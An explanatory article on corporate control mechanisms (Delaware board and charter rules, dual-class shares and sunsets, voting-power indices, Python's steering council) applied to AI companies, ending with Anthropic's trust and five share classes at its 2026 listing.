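# Spreading control of an AI organisation as it grows: founder sunsets, trusts, nonprofits and cooperatives

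## What control of an organisation consists of

Control of an organisation is the power to choose the people who run it, approve its largest decisions and change its rules. In a new company, the founders usually have all of that power. As the company grows, it brings in investors, staff and partners who want some of it, and the founders have to decide how much to share and with whom. At companies that build artificial intelligence (AI), who has control has become a public issue. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, put its business under a nonprofit, and Anthropic, which makes Claude, gave an outside trust the right to elect directors. Both presented these arrangements as a way to keep a powerful technology working for humanity and not only for shareholders. Older arrangements include founder votes that lapse after some years and cooperatives in which every member has one vote. All of these arrangements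 combine a few basic parts of the law of organisations in different ways.

### Who decides, and who can dismiss whom

American startups usually incorporate in Delaware, as Weiss notes in the 2026 law-review article *Aligned Structuring of AI Startups*, so that state's rules are a convenient model. Under the Delaware Code's *Subchapter VII. Meetings, Elections, Voting and Notice*, shareholders cast one vote per share unless the company's charter provides otherwise, and they elect directors every year. The directors form the board, which manages the company or supervises those who do. The board normally appoints the chief executive, who makes daily decisions such as whom to hire, what to build and when to release it. The law does not fix the chief executive's powers; under the Delaware Code's *Subchapter IV. Directors and Officers*, the board or the bylaws (the company's internal rulebook)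 set an officer's duties.

Dismissal works through the same chain. Holders of a majority of the voting shares can remove a director, usually without giving a reason. Directors cannot remove one another, a rule that Mondaq's *Removal of Directors of a Delaware Corporation* explains through a 2010 court decision. Shareholders normally cannot dismiss the chief executive themselves. *Gorman v. Salamone*, by the law firm Hodgson Russ, describes a 2015 case in which a Delaware court struck down a bylaw that let shareholders remove officers; only the charter can give them that power. An owner of 60% of the votes who wants a new chief executive must therefore first install a board that agrees. Some companies stagger their boards, so that only a third of the seats come up for election each year. Shareholders of these companies can remove a sitting director only for misconduct or some other good cause,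 so a new majority owner may need two annual elections to win most of the seats.

The charter, which Delaware lawyers call the certificate of incorporation, ranks above the bylaws. According to the Delaware Code's *Subchapter I. Formation*, it must state the company's purpose (though "any lawful act" is enough) and the powers of each class of share, and it may require a larger majority than usual for any decision. To amend the charter, the board must propose a change and holders of a majority of the voting shares must approve it, so neither side can normally rewrite it against the other's will, as Open Casebook's *DGCL Sec. 242* explains. Under the Delaware Code's *Subchapter VIII. Amendment of Certificate of Incorporation; Changes in Capital and Capital Stock*, an amendment that would damage the special rights of one class of shares also needs a majority within that class, which is an important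 protection for founders and trusts. By contrast, the board can withdraw a promise on the company's website at its next meeting.

### Control rights and economic rights

A share normally combines economic rights, which are claims to profits, dividends and the proceeds of a sale, with control rights, which are powers to choose directors, approve major decisions and change the rules. Geronimo (2017), in *De Facto Control*, points out that economic rights grow in proportion to the holding, so 10% of the shares earns 10% of the dividends. Control rights need not be proportional, and a charter can separate them from economic rights entirely. According to a Delaware Courts ruling, Fox Corporation, the American broadcaster, has one class of shares with one vote each and another with no votes except where its charter or the law requires them.

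Variant's *AI Governance*, an essay by a fund that invests in startups, gives several examples of separating voting control from economic ownership. At the clothing company Patagonia, a trust holds all the voting stock but only 2% of the equity, and a nonprofit that pays for climate work holds the other 98%. The foundation behind Novo Nordisk, the Danish drug maker, has about 28% of the equity and 77% of the votes. At Meta, Mark Zuckerberg has about 13% of the equity and a majority of the votes. The technique is similar in each case but serves different purposes. Patagonia's trustees would gain little from selling the company, whereas Meta's arrangement keeps a founder in charge after he has given up most of the equity. Variant acknowledges that if the body with the votes goes wrong, the other owners cannot vote it out.

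### Five legal forms

An ordinary for-profit company belongs to its shareholders, who elect the directors and have a claim to its profits. The directors may consider staff, customers or the public only to the extent that doing so also serves the shareholders' financial interests, according to the law firm Cooley's *Court Holds Revlon Duties Don't Apply to PBC in Change-of-Control Transaction* (2026). Weiss thinks this limit is looser than it sounds, because courts rarely second-guess directors who can plausibly point to long-term value.

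A public benefit corporation (PBC) is a for-profit company whose charter names a public benefit. The Delaware Code's *Subchapter XV. Public Benefit Corporations* requires a PBC's directors to balance that benefit against the shareholders' returns and the interests of the people the company affects. Shareholders still elect the board, and the other people it affects have no right to sue.

A nonprofit has no shareholders, and nobody may take its surplus as profit. Some nonprofits have members who elect the board. In others the directors choose and remove one another, as OpenAI's directors reportedly could under its 2016 bylaws. The main outside check on such a board is the state's attorney general.

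In a purpose trust, trustees hold property, often shares, for a stated cause instead of for named people. Such a trust can exist only where a statute permits it. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is a purpose trust. Its trustees have no financial stake in the company and elect their own successors.

A cooperative belongs to its workers, users or suppliers, and each member has one vote regardless of how much capital they have put in. Members commonly divide any surplus according to how much they worked for the cooperative or traded with it. One vote per member is also Delaware's default for corporations without shares.

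Organisations can combine these forms. At OpenAI, a nonprofit controls a PBC, and Anthropic is a PBC in which a purpose trust holds a special class of shares.

### How growth moves control

A company that needs money usually sells new shares. The founders keep the same number of shares, but the total grows, so their percentage falls. This is called dilution. If the new shares make up a fraction *d* of the enlarged total, each shareholder who did not buy any keeps 1 − *d* of their earlier percentage. Founders who start with 100% and sell a fifth of the company in each round hold 80% after the first round, 64% after the second and 51.2% after the third, then lose their majority in the fourth, which leaves them with about 41%. Their smaller percentage can still be worth more money if the company has become more valuable. In Delaware, founders have a right to buy enough new shares to keep their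 percentage only if the charter grants it.

Board seats shift along with the votes. In the usual pattern Weiss describes, the lead investor in each large funding round gets a seat. Founders start with the whole board, then share it equally with investors, often with a director both sides accept to break ties. At a late stage, investors may hold most of the seats. They tend to get vetoes over large decisions well before then.

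Control can shift all at once in a crisis. MPower Financing, a Delaware PBC that lends to international students, ran short of cash after it failed to raise equity in late 2024. Two lenders who already owned about a quarter of its common stock offered a rescue that gave them an option to convert their debt into shares at $2.25 each, compared with $15.50 in the last funding round. Converting would raise their stake to about 85%. A further agreement entitled them to name seven directors, a majority of the board, and to veto mergers, charter changes and the hiring of managers. Other shareholders sued, and a Delaware court dismissed the case in July 2026. Cooley reports that the judge held that directors of a PBC have no duty to get shareholders the best price when control changes hands, because the law requires them to balance other interests as well. The plaintiffs had challenged only the directors'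 search for a better financial deal and never alleged that the directors had ignored the public benefit. PBC status did not prevent the shift in control, and it gave the directors more freedom to allow it.

Special classes of shares can preserve control despite dilution. A charter may give one class extra votes per share, and many founders use this to keep a majority of the votes with a minority of the equity. It may also give a class the right to elect a set number of directors, however small the class becomes. Holders who elect four of seven directors will still do so after ten more funding rounds, provided the board stays the same size, and only they can remove those four without cause. This works equally well for a founder and a trust, and Anthropic's trust elects its directors through such a class.

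### Why a share of the votes is not a share of power

Suppose that two people own a company, one with 50.1% of the votes and the other with 49.9%, and that a simple majority decides. The holdings are almost equal, yet the first owner wins every vote and the second might as well stay at home. Mathematicians have devised indices to measure this gap between votes and power. One of the simplest bears the name of John Banzhaf, who published it in 1965. To calculate it:

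1. List every group of holders with enough votes to pass a motion.
2. In each group, mark each holder whose departure would make the motion fail. That holder has a "swing".
3. Divide each holder's swings by the total number of swings.

If two owners hold 50.1% and 49.9%, the winning groups are the first owner alone and both owners together. Only the first owner has a swing in either group, so the index is 100% for the first owner and 0% for the second. If three holders have 40%, 30% and 30%, any two of them can pass a motion, so there are three winning pairs, and both members of each pair have a swing. Nobody has a swing in the group of all three, because any two would still win without the third. Each holder therefore has two of the six swings, or a third of the power, even though one holds ten percentage points more than the others.

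| Holdings (%) | Votes needed | Power index (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 50.1, 49.9 | more than half | 100, 0 |
| 50.1, 49.9 | two thirds | 50, 50 |
| 40, 30, 30 | more than half | 33.3 each |
| 50, 49, 1 | more than half | 60, 20, 20 |
| 60, 20, 20 | more than half | 100, 0, 0 |
| 60, 20, 20 | 81% | 33.3 each |

The example with 50%, 49% and 1% comes from Geronimo, who used it to argue that Philippine limits on foreign ownership are based on the wrong measure, because the holder of 1% has as much power as the holder of 49%. The voting threshold matters as much as the holdings do. If it is high enough, an owner with 60% needs everybody's consent.

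*Backbone of complex networks of corporations* (2009) points out that a shareholder's control also depends on how dispersed the other shares are. If one holder has 30% and seventy others have 1% each, and each of the seventy votes by coin toss, the large holder's vote decides the result more than 99.9% of the time. Many small holders also don't vote. *The Origin of Corporate Control Power* (2021), whose data on Chinese listed companies now cover 2000 to 2024, found that the shares present at meetings were on average about equal to the combined stake of the ten largest holders. Giving shares to thousands of people may therefore spread the money widely but leave control with whoever still has a large block.

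A weakness of the index is that it treats every alliance as equally likely, when some shareholders are more likely to vote together than others. If the two holders of 30% always vote together, they have 60% of the vote and the holder of 40% has no power. Anthropic's seven co-founders have made such an alliance formal by casting 50.1% of the vote on general shareholder matters through one entity.

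Some power over an organisation does not depend on votes. OpenAI's board used its formal authority to dismiss the chief executive, Sam Altman, on 17 November 2023. Almost all the staff threatened to quit, and Microsoft, OpenAI's largest backer, announced that it would hire him. Five days later he was back, and three of the four directors who had voted him out lost their seats. Weiss concludes that cash, computing power and key people can count for as much as board seats. He uses a small model to show how an investor can change the decision of even a wholly public-spirited controller without casting a vote. Suppose a product is worth 15 to society with a safety feature and 5 without it, and an investor on whom the company depends will withdraw unless it releases the product at once, without the feature. The controller releases the weaker version, because a bankrupt company would deliver nothing.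 If the values are instead 5 with the feature and −5 without it, the controller lets the company close, and society loses a product that would have been worth 5.

### Three questions to ask of any structure

Arguments about who should control AI companies often treat three separate questions as one. One is how concentrated control is inside the organisation, meaning how few people, acting together, can choose the directors, approve major decisions and change the rules.

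Another question is whether the organisation keeps to its purpose. Mission drift is a lasting move away from the stated purpose. It can happen without anyone doing anything wrong; in Weiss's model, the controller who gives in to the investor is honest throughout. Corruption is narrower and means that someone uses a position in the organisation for private gain, against its rules or interests. Rules that bar trustees from owning shares remove one motive for corruption, but they do not improve the trustees' judgement. Weiss warns that outsiders may know too little about the technology to recognise a danger.

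The remaining question is how much power the organisation has over everyone else, including customers, competitors, governments and people who have never used its products. Hardly any of them have a vote in it.

A structure can do well on one of these and badly on another. Novo Nordisk's foundation holds most of the company's votes, so control is very concentrated, but the foundation's articles require it to keep those votes, which prevents a bidder from buying the company and abandoning its purpose. A cooperative with ten thousand equal members spreads control very widely, but unless its rules forbid it, the members can vote to sell the business and share the money. If the cooperative kept its equal votes and its purpose but came to own the only AI system that a country's hospitals relied on, patients would depend on an organisation in which they had no vote.

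## Founder votes that shrink or expire

Many technology founders protect their voting majority from dilution with dual-class shares. One class carries more votes than the other for the same economic stake. Founders keep the high-vote shares, usually with ten votes each, and sell one-vote shares to the public when the company first lists on a stock exchange (its initial public offering, or IPO). A sunset is a charter rule that ends these special voting rights on a set date or after an event such as a founder's departure. Some sunsets restrain founders much more than others, mainly because many depend on events the founders control.

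### The arithmetic of ten-vote shares

Suppose that founders hold a fraction *e* of the equity, all of it in ten-vote shares, and everyone else holds one-vote shares. The founders then have 10*e* votes for every 1 − *e* votes that the others have, which makes 1 + 9*e* in total. Their share of the vote is

10*e* / (1 + 9*e*).

Founders whose shares carry ten votes each, against one for other shares, hold a majority of the votes if they own more than 1/11 of the equity, or about 9.1%. With twenty votes per share, they need more than 1/21, or about 4.8%.

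Take founders who start with 40% of the equity and go through four funding rounds, each of which dilutes them by 20%.

| Stage | Founders' equity (%) | Founders' votes (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 40.0 | 87.0 |
| After round 1 | 32.0 | 82.5 |
| After round 2 | 25.6 | 77.5 |
| After round 3 | 20.5 | 72.0 |
| After round 4 | 16.4 | 66.2 |

The founders' percentage stake has fallen by more than half, but they still win every ordinary vote. At the same rate of dilution, they would keep their majority until the seventh round. A sunset after the fourth round would immediately cut their vote from about 66% to 16.4%. They might still be the largest shareholders, but the other shareholders together could outvote them.

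Share buybacks can reverse dilution. If the company buys back and cancels a tenth of all its shares, none of them from the founders, the founders' equity rises from 16.4% to 18.2% and their vote to 69%, without the founders spending any of their own money. A company can also raise money or pay its staff with non-voting shares, like one of Fox's two classes, which dilutes the founders' equity without reducing their control.

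### What ends the extra votes

A sunset by date takes effect a set number of years after the IPO. When Yelp, the review site, listed in 2012, its charter set the dual-class structure to end after seven years. Kim and Michaely (2019), in *Sticking around Too Long?*, consider this the effective kind of sunset because the date arrives whether or not it suits the founders. The founders' best chance of escaping it is to amend the charter beforehand, while they still have a majority of the votes and a board they elected. A charter can prevent this by requiring the one-vote shareholders to approve any extension separately. Kim and Michaely suggest a more flexible version in which those shareholders decide, perhaps every seven years, whether to keep the structure, so that a founder they trust could stay in control.

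Other sunsets take effect when the founders' stake falls below a threshold. In the example above, a threshold of 20% would end the extra votes in the fourth round, when the founders still had about two thirds of the vote. A threshold of 10% would not take effect until the seventh round, when they would lose their majority anyway. Founders can delay the sunset by borrowing against their shares instead of selling them, or by having the company buy back other shareholders' shares.

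A third method converts each ten-vote share into a one-vote share when its owner sells it. This stops a founder from selling control to a stranger, but it can give a founder who does not sell a larger share of the vote. Suppose a founder and a group of venture capitalists each own 20% of a company in ten-vote shares, and the public owns the other 60% in one-vote shares. The founder has 43.5% of the vote. When the venture capitalists sell all their shares, those shares convert, and the founder's share of the vote rises to 71.4% without the founder buying any shares.

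Cremers, Lauterbach and Pajuste's *The Life-Cycle of Dual Class Firm Valuation* (2018), later extended to cover American IPOs from 1980 to 2019, tracked the "wedge", the gap between a holder's percentage of the votes and percentage of the equity. Over roughly the first five years after an IPO, the equity share of founders who still helped run their companies fell from 30.9% to 22.7%, while their wedge grew from 20.8 to 24.3 percentage points. Other insiders also sold shares, but their wedge shrank.

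Charters may also exempt some transfers from conversion, such as those to a trust that the founder sets up, so the votes can last beyond the founder's death. Staff working on a 2018 speech by Robert Jackson, a member of the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), therefore counted a charter as perpetual if it allowed transfers into a trust.

A founder's death or departure can trigger the expiry of founder votes. After a death, a charter may let heirs or chosen successors keep the votes for a time. A founder who controls the board can avoid departure by keeping a title indefinitely, and a loosely drafted rule may treat a founder who keeps only a board seat as not having left. When several founders share the votes, the rule also has to set how many must die or leave before the votes start to expire. At Anthropic, the founders' special share starts to expire only when two or fewer co-founders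 or their successors remain, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’*.

Term limits restrict time in office rather than voting shares. For example, a rule might bar anyone from serving as chief executive or director for more than eight years. But a founder who leaves office with a majority of the votes can choose the successor or change the rule. Vladimir Putin is a well-known political example of both. He reached Russia's limit of two consecutive presidential terms in 2008, became prime minister under an ally, and returned as president in 2012. In 2020 he obtained a constitutional amendment that let him stand again. Member-run bodies also have leaders who stay on for decades. A term limit is therefore most useful when someone other than the outgoing leader controls the choice of successor.

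Effective sunsets are rare. Kim and Michaely collected the charter provisions of American dual-class companies by hand and found that 66.2% had some kind of sunset, but only 6.4% had one based on time. Most of the others took effect only if insiders transferred their shares or reduced their joint stake, which insiders who want to keep control can decline to do.

### Founder control and the value of companies

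Researchers have studied at length whether any of this matters to investors. In *The Throne vs. the Kingdom*, Wasserman (2017) looked at companies long before an IPO, using annual surveys of 6,130 American startups in technology and the life sciences, collected between 2005 and 2012. He gave each company a control score from 0 to 2, with one point if a founder was still chief executive and another if founders and other insiders held more than half of the board seats. He compared the score with the company's valuation at its latest funding round. About half of the companies answered more than once, so he could compare each of them with itself over time, which removes the effect of any fixed difference in quality between startups.

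Wasserman's estimates imply that each additional point of founder control went with a valuation 14.6% to 18.0% lower. He reports 17.1% to 22.0%, but those are the increases in value that went with one point less control. The estimates themselves are changes of −0.158 and −0.199 in the natural logarithm of value. The pattern was absent in startups two years old or younger and strong from the third year on.

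In one of his cases, Lew Cirne founded Wily Technology in 1997, raised two large rounds of venture capital and gave the investors three of the five board seats. The board replaced him as chief executive before the next round, and his successor later sold the company for $375 million. Cirne acknowledged that he could not have achieved this himself, but he regretted the decisions that had led to his removal, and at his next company he took care to keep control of the board.

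The comparison cannot establish that giving up control made companies more valuable. A startup that begins to do well attracts venture capitalists, who pay a high price and ask for board seats in return, so success may come before the loss of control. Comparing the same company across years does not solve this, because its prospects change too. Wasserman says he does not assume in his tests that causation goes in only one direction.

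Public companies show a similar change with age. Cremers and colleagues matched 563 dual-class companies with 563 single-class companies of similar size and profitability in the same industry that had listed within two years of them. They measured value by Tobin's q, roughly a company's market value divided by the book value of its assets. At the end of the IPO year, the dual-class companies averaged 3.20 and the others 2.81, a premium of about 14%. The premium then faded, and the dual-class companies were worth less on average from seven to nine years after the IPO. The early premium depends on the matching, because dual-class firms had lower valuations from the start in the raw averages for all companies, which differ in size, age and industry.

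Companies with a founder aged 49 or younger still in a leading role at the IPO had the largest premium and later the steepest fall. Cremers and colleagues think young founders' ideas benefit for a while from protection against impatient investors. Dual-class companies whose wedge had widened since the IPO lost about 0.5 of Tobin's q relative to single-class companies by the seventh and eighth years. Where the wedge had not widened, the loss was about 0.2 and not statistically significant.

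Kim and Michaely reached much the same conclusion after studying 920 dual-class companies between 1971 and 2015. They counted a company as mature from the twelfth year after its IPO. Young dual-class companies had valuations about 9% higher than single-class ones, but this advantage disappeared as they aged. Their profit margins, output per worker and pace of innovation also deteriorated relative to single-class companies of the same age. Where both kinds of share traded publicly, the premium for high-vote shares was 3.8 percentage points higher at mature companies than at young ones. Both kinds usually have similar claims to profits, so the higher premium suggests that those who control mature companies get more benefits that other shareholders don't receive.

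Their most persuasive evidence comes from how share prices moved when companies announced a change. When young companies announced that they would create high-vote shares, their prices rose about 3.5% more than market movements would predict, while those of mature companies fell about 1.2%. When mature companies announced that they would move to one vote per share, their prices rose 4.4%. There was no significant reaction when young companies did the same. These price movements reflect investors' expectations within days of the announcement, and are less open to the objection that dual-class companies were different to begin with. But they still come from companies that chose to make the change.

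According to Governance Intelligence's *SEC’s Jackson rejects permanent dual-class stock* (2018), Jackson accepted in the speech that founder control can help a young company for a limited time, but argued that permanent control creates "corporate royalty". The SEC's *Data Appendix to “The Case Against Corporate Royalty”* (2018) compares 157 dual-class IPOs between 2001 and 2016, 71 with a sunset and 86 without. After allowing for industry, year, profitability and other differences, the two groups had similar valuations for the first two years. From the third year on, Tobin's q was about 0.66 lower at the companies without a sunset, a gap that Jackson's staff put at 37% of the typical value for a company with one.

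That 37% is weaker evidence than it looks. The unadjusted gap between the typical companies in each group was about 19%, and only after nine years or more. The appendix does not separate date-based sunsets from the kinds Kim and Michaely consider ineffective, so some of the difference probably reflects the sort of founder who accepts a sunset rather than the sunset itself. Jackson's staff call the analysis preliminary, and it includes only 14 companies that gave up their dual-class shares, too few to show much about what happens afterwards.

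### Why founders rarely give up the votes

Lucian Bebchuk and Kobi Kastiel, two legal scholars, made the best-known argument against perpetual founder control in 2017. As Cremers and colleagues summarise it, the founder's special vision matters most when the company is young and less once the company has carried it out. Meanwhile the founder sells equity, and so bears less of the loss from any decision that benefits the founder at the company's expense. At some point, founder control therefore does more harm than good. Because nobody knows in advance when that point will come, Bebchuk and Kastiel propose a vote of the other shareholders after a fixed number of years.

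They also argue that founders will not correct the problem themselves, and a simple example supports this. Suppose a company is worth $10 billion and changing to one vote per share would raise its value by 10%. A founder with 16.4% of the equity would gain $164 million but lose control. If control is worth more than that to the founder, in money, status or freedom to pursue favourite projects, the founder will refuse, even though the other shareholders would gain $836 million. A founder with 5% would gain only $50 million, so the more shares founders sell, the stronger their incentive to keep control.

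Cremers and colleagues found that 124 of 695 dual-class companies, about 18%, had moved to a single class of shares within nine years of their IPO. These moves were most common between the fourth and sixth years and became rarer afterwards, when the valuation evidence suggests they would help most. Kim and Michaely found a similar share, 15%, among companies that listed between 1994 and 2015.

### The case for lasting control

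Defenders of founder control argue that investors who know little about a difficult technology may punish a public company for spending that will take ten years to earn a return, and that a founder who cannot be outvoted can ignore them. *Why Dual-Class Stock* (2018), published by the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance in reply to Jackson and a fellow commissioner, presents the growth of dual-class shares as a response to changes in corporate governance since the 1980s, including the changing role of institutional investors such as pension funds. On this view, the extra votes restore a balance that those changes upset. A controlling founder can also make promises to staff, suppliers and customers that a new majority would be tempted to break.

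The valuation studies do not refute this, because they report averages and some founders continue to add value long after an IPO. In two of the three additional tests that Cremers and colleagues ran, the dual-class discount appeared only from the ninth year, and they concede that their main results may date it somewhat too early. They also acknowledge that the early premium may have nothing to do with protecting founders. Perhaps companies that investors already admired had enough bargaining power to insist on dual-class shares, and their valuations later returned to normal. Sales grew at almost the same rate in both groups of matched companies during the first three years, which gives some reason to doubt this explanation, but the researchers do not claim to have ruled it out.

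A more basic problem for AI companies is that firm value does not measure safety or fidelity to a mission. Tobin's q reflects the money that investors expect to receive. If a laboratory gives up a year's revenue to delay a dangerous model, its value falls, even if its stated purpose required the delay. A company that released the model and left other people to bear the damage might look well governed by the same measure. In a draft prospectus seen by Reuters and described by The Straits Times, Anthropic defends its co-founders' control by calling them "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission", and warns investors that the structure may lead to decisions that lower the value of their shares.

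This argument justifies control by founders who are committed to the mission and have good judgement, but a perpetual structure equally protects founders who lose either, and it provides no way to tell which kind the company has. A sunset normally passes control to the other shareholders in proportion to their capital, and most of them have invested for a return. This spreads control but may make the company's purpose less secure. Founders who want the mission to outlast their own votes need to decide who will receive those votes, as well as when.

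### Meta and SpaceX

Two of the companies developing leading AI models are each under the voting control of one person. Meta had 2,196,045,588 Class A shares and 342,377,716 Class B shares in April 2026, according to its *Form 10-Q* (2026). Class A shares have one vote each and Class B shares have ten, so Class B made up 13.5% of the shares and 60.9% of the votes. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's founder, chairman and chief executive, owns nearly all the Class B shares, according to a shareholder proposal published in PRI's *Disclose Votes by Share Class at Meta (FACEBOOK, INC.)*. Ordinary dilution is unlikely to end his control, because if he sold nothing, Meta could issue about 1.2 billion more Class A shares, an increase of 56%, before he lost his majority.

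Some shareholders have asked for a sunset. A proposal in PRI's *Give Each Share an Equal Vote at Meta (FACEBOOK, INC.)* called on the board to move to one vote per share, preferably within seven years. According to Boardroom Alpha, the proposal was on the ballot for Meta's 2026 annual meeting and the board opposed it. Barchart (2026) reports that shareholders rejected the outside investors' proposals at that meeting, and that holders of more than 92% of the voting power took part. Zuckerberg held almost 61% of all votes, enough to defeat the proposal alone. The other participants held roughly 31%, so they would have lost by about two to one even if they had all voted in favour. Readers cannot tell from Meta's own figures how many of them did, because the company does not publish its results by share class.

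The same arrangement has allowed Meta to resist outside pressure on matters other than votes. In the case of children's safety, this protection from investors did not make the company more careful of the public. Shareholder activists tried for years to raise the issue at its annual meetings. In August 2026 Meta agreed to pay up to $18 billion to resolve concerns about it, The Straits Times reports.

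SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket company, also became an AI company when it acquired xAI, the maker of the Grok chatbot. It filed publicly for its IPO in May 2026 and listed in June. Musk held 85.1% of the votes at the time of the filing, according to Axios' *Elon Musk's SpaceX IPO filing is out* (2026). Class A shares carry one vote each and Class B shares carry ten. investingLive (2026) gives Musk's holdings as 12.3% of Class A and 93.6% of Class B. An amended prospectus in June showed that he would keep more than 82% of the votes after the offering, according to JBizNews' *Going Public, Staying in Command* (2026).

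Musk is also protected against dismissal because only Class B shareholders can remove him as chief executive, as chairman or from the board, and he controls the Class B vote. Fortune (2026) quotes a letter from fund overseers who objected that Musk can lose his job only by voting against himself. New Class A shares could dilute his vote on other matters but not on his removal, because Class A shareholders can't vote on it. SpaceX also chose "controlled company" status, which lets it operate without a majority of independent directors.

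A sunset to one vote per share disperses control only if the founder has already parted with most of the equity. Musk has more votes than Zuckerberg, but he also owns far more of his company. The percentages in the May filing are consistent only if Class B made up about 46% of all shares, which would put Musk's total holding at about half of the equity. The fund overseers, writing before the filing became public, had put it at 42%, with 79% of the votes. If every share carried one vote, Zuckerberg would fall from 61% of the votes to about 13%, and investors could replace the board. Musk would probably still have a little under half, enough to win most votes when some shareholders don't vote, although he would lose his veto over his own removal.

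### Python's elected council

An organisation without shares has to spread control in another way. Guido van Rossum released the programming language Python in 1991 and had the final say over its design for 27 years, under the half-joking title of "benevolent dictator for life". His authority depended on the consent of the core developers, the programmers who had the right to change Python's code. He did not own the language, and anyone who disagreed with him could copy the code under its open licence and develop a separate version.

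Van Rossum gave up the role in July 2018 after a bitter dispute over PEP 572, a proposal for a new way of assigning values to variables. No rule required him to leave, and he declined to name a successor, so the core developers had to decide how to govern themselves. They drew up seven rival plans, some of which kept a single leader, and in December voted for a five-person steering council.

The core developers elect the council after each major release of the language, now about once a year. They can remove a member, or the whole council, by a two-thirds vote. There is no term limit, but members must win each new election to stay. Van Rossum won a seat on the first council in early 2019 and did not serve on the second. He went from sole authority to one vote in five and then to none within about 18 months. Most company founders give up control far more slowly, but he had no shares to protect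 and lost no money by leaving.

Large technology companies employ many of the core developers, and a company with enough of them might win several council seats even when all votes are equal. PEP 13, the document that sets out Python's governance, therefore allows at most two of the five members to work for the same employer. If three employees of one company finish in the top five, the lowest-ranked of them gives way to the next candidate. If a member changes jobs during a term and breaks the limit, someone has to resign. No single employer can hold a majority under these rules, though two companies with a common interest could still fill four of the five seats.

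## Anthropic: a trust that gains board seats and founders who keep a majority vote

Seven former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021. The founders gave an outside trust the right to elect a growing number of directors, and eventually a majority of the board. Then, as they prepared to sell shares to the public, they gave themselves a single share with 50.1% of the vote on general shareholder matters. Both arrangements were in place when Anthropic listed on Nasdaq on 19 November 2026. Mascarenhas and Lipschultz, in *Anthropic IPO raises $107.3 billion, surpassing SpaceX's record debut*, call it the first listing by a frontier AI laboratory, although SpaceX, which included xAI, had listed five months earlier.

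### The trust and its trustees

Anthropic's 2021 charter committed it to develop AI for the "cultural, social and technological improvement of humanity". Later versions replaced this with "the long term benefit of humanity" (Willison, 2026). Either purpose is broad enough to justify releasing a powerful model or holding it back, so a great deal depends on who interprets it. In most public benefit corporations (PBCs), a board elected entirely by shareholders does this.

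Anthropic set up the Long-Term Benefit Trust in 2023 so that people with no money in the company would choose some of its directors. The trust holds a special class of stock, Class T. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed with the SEC on 26 October, Class T lets the trust elect and remove a fixed group of directors but carries no economic rights and no vote on matters that go to shareholders generally. A charter amendment in September 2026 merged the trust's 1,000 Class T shares into one without changing its powers.

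Anthropic intends the trust to have five trustees with expertise in AI safety, national security, public policy and social enterprise. They serve one-year terms and elect their own successors, so neither shareholders nor the public that the trust is supposed to benefit has a regular vote on who serves. A majority of trustees could presumably drop a colleague within a year.

Unpublished rules may also apply. In *Anthropic's corporate structure*, the pseudonymous writer loops (2026) noted on 7 October that neither the trust agreement nor a separate voting agreement was public. The trust appears to be a party to the voting agreement, which could oblige it to choose directors in a particular way. The writer argued that a company with a public purpose should publish both agreements.

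A purpose trust has no named beneficiaries who could sue trustees for neglecting their duties, so someone else needs the right to enforce it. Anthropic's agreement gives that right to the company and to groups of stockholders who have held enough equity for long enough. Those stockholders may lose money when the trustees do their job well, for example if the board delays a profitable model because it is unsafe.

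### How the trust reached a majority of the board

The trust gained its seats in stages, based on time and on how much money Anthropic had raised. The company promised that the trust would elect a majority of the board by September 2027. Jay Kreps, a software entrepreneur, joined as a trust appointee in 2024, and Reed Hastings, a co-founder of Netflix, followed in 2025. Chris Liddell, a former official in Donald Trump's White House, became a director in February 2026. When Vas Narasimhan, the head of the drug maker Novartis, joined on 14 April, Anthropic announced that trust appointees now made up a majority.

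Outside observers disagreed about which directors the company had counted as trust appointees. Its announcements about Kreps and Hastings had mentioned the trust, but the one about Liddell had not. Ewan Kingston, a professor of business ethics, first took Liddell to be the fourth appointee, then decided that Anthropic had more likely counted Daniela Amodei, its president and co-founder. If so, the April majority consisted of one founder and only three people from outside the company.

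The charter makes Liddell the more likely of the two. Before the listing, as loops describes it, the board's seven seats divided as follows:

| Who elected the director | Seats | Directors in October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Common shareholders | 2 | Dario Amodei, Daniela Amodei |
| Preferred shareholders (investors) | 1 | Yasmin Razavi |
| Long-Term Benefit Trust | 4 | Reed Hastings, Vas Narasimhan, Chris Liddell (by elimination), one vacancy |

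The registration statement defines the trust's majority as a majority of the board's authorised seats, whether or not anyone occupies them. On a board of seven, that means four seats. The trust could therefore have this majority without having elected most of the sitting directors. Kreps resigned on 22 May, 38 days after the announcement, and the trust had still not replaced him on 7 October. That left three directors elected by the trust and three elected by shareholders. Under the charter then in force, the chief executive, Dario Amodei, could break a tie unless he had a conflict of interest. So for at least four and a half months, the shareholders' directors could have won any vote that split the board along those lines.

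The design did not cause the problem, because the trust could have restored its majority at any time by filling the seat. But a single resignation is enough to end a majority of one, and restoring this one depended on how quickly a small group of part-time outsiders could find a replacement.

The trust was short of members. After Kreps left, Kingston counted three trustees: Neil Buddy Shah, a leader in global health who chairs the trust; Richard Fontaine, a national security specialist; and Ben Bernanke, a former chairman of the Federal Reserve. If they decide by simple majority, two of them can choose the directors who control one of the world's most valuable companies.

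Critics also question the trustees' expertise. Two early trustees were experts in AI safety, and Kingston quotes Zach Stein-Perlman's concern that nobody with the same expertise had replaced them. Kingston thinks the trust is well equipped to consider foreign policy and economic disruption, but less equipped to consider the danger that AI systems escape human control. He acknowledges that Bernanke endorsed *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book about that danger. The trust's choices of directors are open to the same criticism, since all four are known for their work in business or government.

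These choices have some merit. Narasimhan runs a company that must prove its products safe before it can sell them, and he and Liddell make up the board's safety and risk committee. Executives may also find it harder to mislead a director who has managed a large organisation. Zvi Mowshowitz, a long-standing commentator on AI, concludes in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026) that the trust looks like a good governance body but not an AI safety body. The trust's known record consists almost entirely of appointments, so it is difficult to judge whether it has changed any decision about a model.

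### Five classes of share

The listing gave Anthropic five classes of common stock, of which the public could buy only one.

| Class | Main holders | Votes | Economic rights |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors, founders and other shareholders | One per share; together 49.9% of the general vote | Yes |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Certain limited matters only | None |
| F | Founder LLC, the co-founders' company (one share) | 50.1% of the general vote | None |
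| N | Mainly strategic business partners | None, unless the law requires it | Same as Class A |
| T | Long-Term Benefit Trust (one share) | Elects and removes a majority of the board | None |

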